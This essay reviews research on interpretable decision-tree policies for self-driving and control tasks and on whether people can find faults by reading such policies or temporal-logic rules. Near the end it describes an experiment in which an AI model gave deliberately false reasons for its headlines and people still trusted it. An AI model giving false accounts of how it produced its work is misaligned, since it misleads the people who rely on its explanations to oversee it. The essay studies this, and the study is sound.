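Reading a policy before deployment may be worthwhile even if it doesn't help a teammate. When Paleja and colleagues argued for readable policies in self-driving cars in 2022, they had in mind the developers, insurers, police and passengers who want to know how a car makes its decisions. Unlike a teammate, these people aren't busy with a shared task while they read, so they can more easily give the policy their attention. They need policies that drive well, and they need to be able to tell from reading a policy whether it is safe. Paleja and colleagues have good evidence that readable policies can drive well, and a sound argument that computers can check them quickly. There is much less evidence that people can find the faults in them.

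### Trees that can drive

The trees in Overcooked chose from a short list of errands, but a car needs exact numbers for steering and acceleration. Paleja and colleagues therefore developed Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, which have a small formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. They trained one to land a simulated spacecraft. When the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is above zero, it sets the engines as follows:

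- main engine = 2.1 × tilt + 0.2
- side engines = 9.8 × tilt − 0.5

Each formula here uses one feature, the craft's tilt. Formulas with more features are harder to read but worked better in this game, where 200 points count as a successful landing. Trees with one feature per formula averaged 190 points, trees with two averaged 258, and trees with all eight averaged 301, about the same as a large neural network.

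The researchers report that their trees beat neural networks at driving by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both figures come from one simulated task, in which a car has to keep traffic flowing on a multi-lane ring road.

| Policy | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one feature per formula | 141 | 1270 |
| Tree, two features per formula | 205 | 1280 |
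| Tree, three features per formula | 269 | 1281 |
| Small network | 221 | 646 |
| Medium network | 3,266 | 1240 |
| Large network | 83,458 | 1012 |

The 33% is the trees' lead over the average of the three networks. Their lead over the medium network, the best of the three, is only about 3%. The large network has 300 to 600 times as many parameters as the trees, but the medium one has only 12 to 23 times as many. The small network, which is about the same size as the trees, is a more telling comparison. It scored half as much as they did, though its results varied widely between training runs. In the other three driving tasks, the best tree came within 2% of the best network or slightly beat it.

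Decision trees that imitated a trained network scored highest in two of the four driving tasks, but did badly in some others. Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply if the imitating tree drives the car itself, because people then read the policy that is actually running.

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) moved to a more realistic simulation of Interstate 94 in Michigan. They trained five trees and three networks to join the highway and leave it at a later exit, then gave each policy ten test drives. A tree with four leaves and two features per formula got the highest score and made no unsafe lane changes. The other four trees made 7, 9, 14 and 30 unsafe lane changes, including moves into gaps that were too small and attempts to enter lanes that did not exist. The networks made 0, 3 and 13, and the largest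 network had the only collision.

All five trees were small enough to read, and four drove unsafely. The researchers learned this by counting events in the simulator, as they did for the networks. They do not report that anyone spotted the faults by reading the trees.

### What a computer can check

A program can check a tree much more thoroughly than a few test drives can. It works down the tree and tracks which values of each feature lead to each leaf, as the pruning program in the Overcooked experiment does. It can then calculate how wrong the car's information would have to be before the car did something unacceptable.

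Suppose that a car accelerates only if the gap ahead is over 20 metres and its speed is under 25 metres per second, and otherwise brakes. The gap is now 15 metres and the speed is 27. For the car to accelerate by mistake, its reading of the gap would have to be wrong by 5 and its reading of the speed by 2. The program takes the larger error, 5, as the distance to that leaf. It does the same for every leaf with an unacceptable output, and the smallest distance is the safety margin:

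margin = min over unacceptable leaves (max over features (change needed))

Real features would need a common scale first, since metres and metres per second are not comparable.

The formulas at the leaves complicate this only slightly. Each one rises or falls steadily with each feature, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the features' ranges. If acceleration is 0.1 × gap − 1, and a leaf covers gaps from 0 to 20 metres, acceleration at that leaf is always between −1 and 1.

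The time this takes is proportional to the number of tests times the number of features. The equivalent problem for neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Engineers can still check some networks, especially small ones, so the trees' advantage is greatest where a network would have to be large.

Paleja and colleagues analysed how long such a check would take, and left safety guarantees for their trees to future work. The check also covers only one decision at a time. A car could make a series of individually acceptable decisions and still crash because of how other drivers responded. The program would need both the tree and a model of the traffic to rule that out.

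### Where the features come from

The check also assumes that the features mean what their names suggest. In the highway simulation, the software supplied the exact distance and speed of the surrounding cars. A real car has to work these out from its sensors, usually with a neural network.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), which Paleja co-wrote, describes a way to get readable features from images without asking people to define them. The researchers give a vision-language model, which handles images and text, some images of a task and a short description of it. For a skiing video game, the model proposed features such as the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. A model then writes a program that extracts these features once other software has divided the images into objects.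 That program is about 20,000 times too slow for training, so the researchers train a small neural network to reproduce its results. A control tree uses the network's outputs to choose actions.

In three simulated tasks, these trees scored higher than neural networks that used the same features, and came close to a network that worked directly from the images. People can read the tree, but part of the system is a black box again. The small network usually matched the program on more than 95% of yes-or-no features. The researchers compared it with the program's output, not with the true state of the game, so any mistakes in the program would not show up as errors.

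This weakens any guarantee about the tree. A program might prove that a car always brakes when a pedestrian is within five metres, but the proof won't help if the network fails to detect the pedestrian. The safety margin offers some protection against small errors in measured distances, but none against a yes-or-no feature that is wrong.

### Following a policy and finding its faults

People still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable, so their ability to read a policy matters. Paleja and co-authors first tested readability with 20 university students, who worked out the outputs of a decision tree and a neural network for scheduling tasks. The students were faster and more accurate with the tree (both p < 0.01) and rated it as more interpretable (p < 0.05).

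Paleja and colleagues ran a larger study of driving policies with 34 people. Each person saw a tree, a neural network and a paragraph of text that listed a tree's rules. They used each one to calculate the car's acceleration and lane change from three sets of inputs. In the highway task, people were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly, so the benefit seems to come from a few simple rules and not from the diagram. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic significantly helped.

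The researchers concluded that trees are "quicker to validate", but they timed how long people took to calculate an output. People unsurprisingly find this easier with a few rules than with a network's many weighted sums. The participants were also given the inputs, whereas someone approving a policy must find the inputs that make it misbehave. A person could calculate every output correctly without checking what the car does when the lane beside it ends. According to Paleja, the benefit to engineers was still untested in 2023.

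In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) studied a task much closer to approving a policy. They used signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing behavior over time. In their game, a robot on a grid wins if it reaches a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. Participants saw a map and a rule restricting the robot's movements, and had to judge whether the robot would win on every path that obeyed the rule.

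Suppose that the target is in column 5, row 7, the opponent is in column 3, row 4, and the robot starts in column 5, row 1. A simple invented rule might be:

- ALWAYS, from time 0 to 30, the column is greater than 1; AND
- EVENTUALLY, from time 0 to 30, the column is 5 and the row is 7.

A robot that obeys this rule could go straight up column 5 and win. But it could also wander into column 3, meet the opponent and lose, so the rule is invalid. If the first line required the column to be greater than 4, the robot could never get close enough to the opponent to lose, and the rule would be valid. The rules in the experiment were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols.

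Fifty-five adults took part, and most judged ten rules each. One group only answered whether each rule was valid. A second group had to draw three winning paths before calling a rule valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. A third group did the same, but a program rejected any path that broke the rule.

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15% (mean and standard deviation), compared with 50% for guessing. It was 62% in the group that simply answered, 66% in the group that drew paths, and 67% in the group with feedback. These differences were not significant (p = 0.453), even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

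The scoring slightly disadvantaged the group with feedback. Its members could give up and guess after three failed attempts to draw a path, and the researchers marked all of these guesses wrong. This happened on 8 of the group's 160 questions, so counting all eight guesses as correct would have raised its accuracy by about five percentage points. The researchers also excluded eight people who had barely engaged with the task, which may have inflated the overall accuracy. With about 15 people left in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from drawing paths.

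The paths people drew suggest one reason why examples helped so little. When a rule was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it (p < 0.001). They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but found winning paths and missed the losing one. Three winning paths can't show that every path obeying the rule wins, and asking for three may have encouraged people to stop looking for a losing path.

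### Interpretability that nobody tested

Hurley and colleagues were following up a study by some of their coworkers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable to people, and found 25. Three cited social science research to support that claim, and none tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the results.

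They then ran their own test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal logic. Each person judged 30 rules for a game of capture the flag, and average accuracy was 45% ± 20%. Participants had to choose between three answers, because they also had to say why a rule was invalid, so random guessing would have given about 33%. In the later study, accuracy was 65% and guessing would have given 50%. Both groups did only modestly better than chance, by 12 and 15 percentage points.

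People tended to recognise valid rules, but they usually missed the fault when a rule allowed the robot's team to lose, which is a dangerous kind of error. People more familiar with formal logic scored somewhat higher, but those who knew it well were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Hurley and colleagues conclude that researchers should define what they mean by "interpretable" and provide evidence for it. They compare the usual practice of claiming interpretability without evidence to "claiming 'accurate' learning methods without providing accuracy measures". The comparison is apt because researchers can measure whether people can use a policy to spot its faults, just as they can measure how well it drives.

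Paleja's own work only partly meets this standard. The studies with 20 and 34 people tested whether trees are easier to follow than networks. But in the 2025 work on features from images, published after this criticism, Paleja and co-authors again called their policies interpretable without testing them on people. They acknowledged this and cited the 34-person study as support. That study did not involve features chosen by a vision-language model, and its participants were not asked to find a fault.

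### How far the results apply to trees

The poor results in these experiments may not carry over to small decision trees. A temporal-logic rule limits a robot's whole path but allows any path within those limits, so a reader has to imagine many possibilities. A decision tree that controls a robot gives a definite action for each situation, and people in the Minecraft quizzes could use such a tree to predict the robot's next move.

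Siu and colleagues showed some of their rules as decision trees and others as formulas or indented English text. People preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. This is evidence against the idea that drawing something as a tree makes it easy to check. But those trees classified paths as allowed or forbidden and did not choose the robot's actions.

Someone checking a driving tree still has a similar problem. They know what the car will do in each situation, but not which situations it will meet or how one action leads to the next. Researchers could test whether engineers can judge a tree's safety despite this by giving them the five trees from the highway experiment, without the results, and asking which ones make unsafe lane changes and when. They could then compare the answers with those of engineers who had only watched the cars drive.

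Dividing the work between people and computers may be better. In the grid game, a program could have searched for losing paths because the researchers had defined winning precisely. They treated winning as a stand-in for goals that are harder to write down, such as driving considerately near cyclists. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate unusual cases that satisfy the written rules, and a person could judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. People would then not have to find the cases themselves, which they did badly.

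### Trust that an explanation has not earned

If people miss faults in rules they can read in full, their trust in an explanation may be a poor guide to whether it is true. The experiment with AI-written headlines supports this concern. Participants who rated answers one at a time gave them about 4 out of 5 on average, and deliberately false reasons did not significantly lower their trust.

In the side-by-side rankings, people trusted reasons more when they came after the headline than before it. They trusted even false reasons more than a bare claim of careful thought.

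It is less clear whether that trust was undeserved. Sharma and colleagues also measured how closely the headlines matched the real ones, and those with false reasons were not significantly worse than those with ordinary reasons. Someone who trusted the assistant to write a decent headline may have been right, even if its explanation of how it wrote the headline was false. Sharma and colleagues did not ask about these two kinds of trust separately. The difference hardly matters for a headline, but a false explanation of why a car braked today could lead an engineer to wrongly expect it to brake tomorrow.

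Comparing policies may also help people decide which to approve. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several rules and asking which one is valid, instead of asking whether a single rule is, because people are too ready to say yes. The headline study supports this suggestion, since people rated false reasons lower only when they could see alternatives. But their rankings were opinions about trust, and nobody has yet tested whether comparing policies helps people find the unsafe one.
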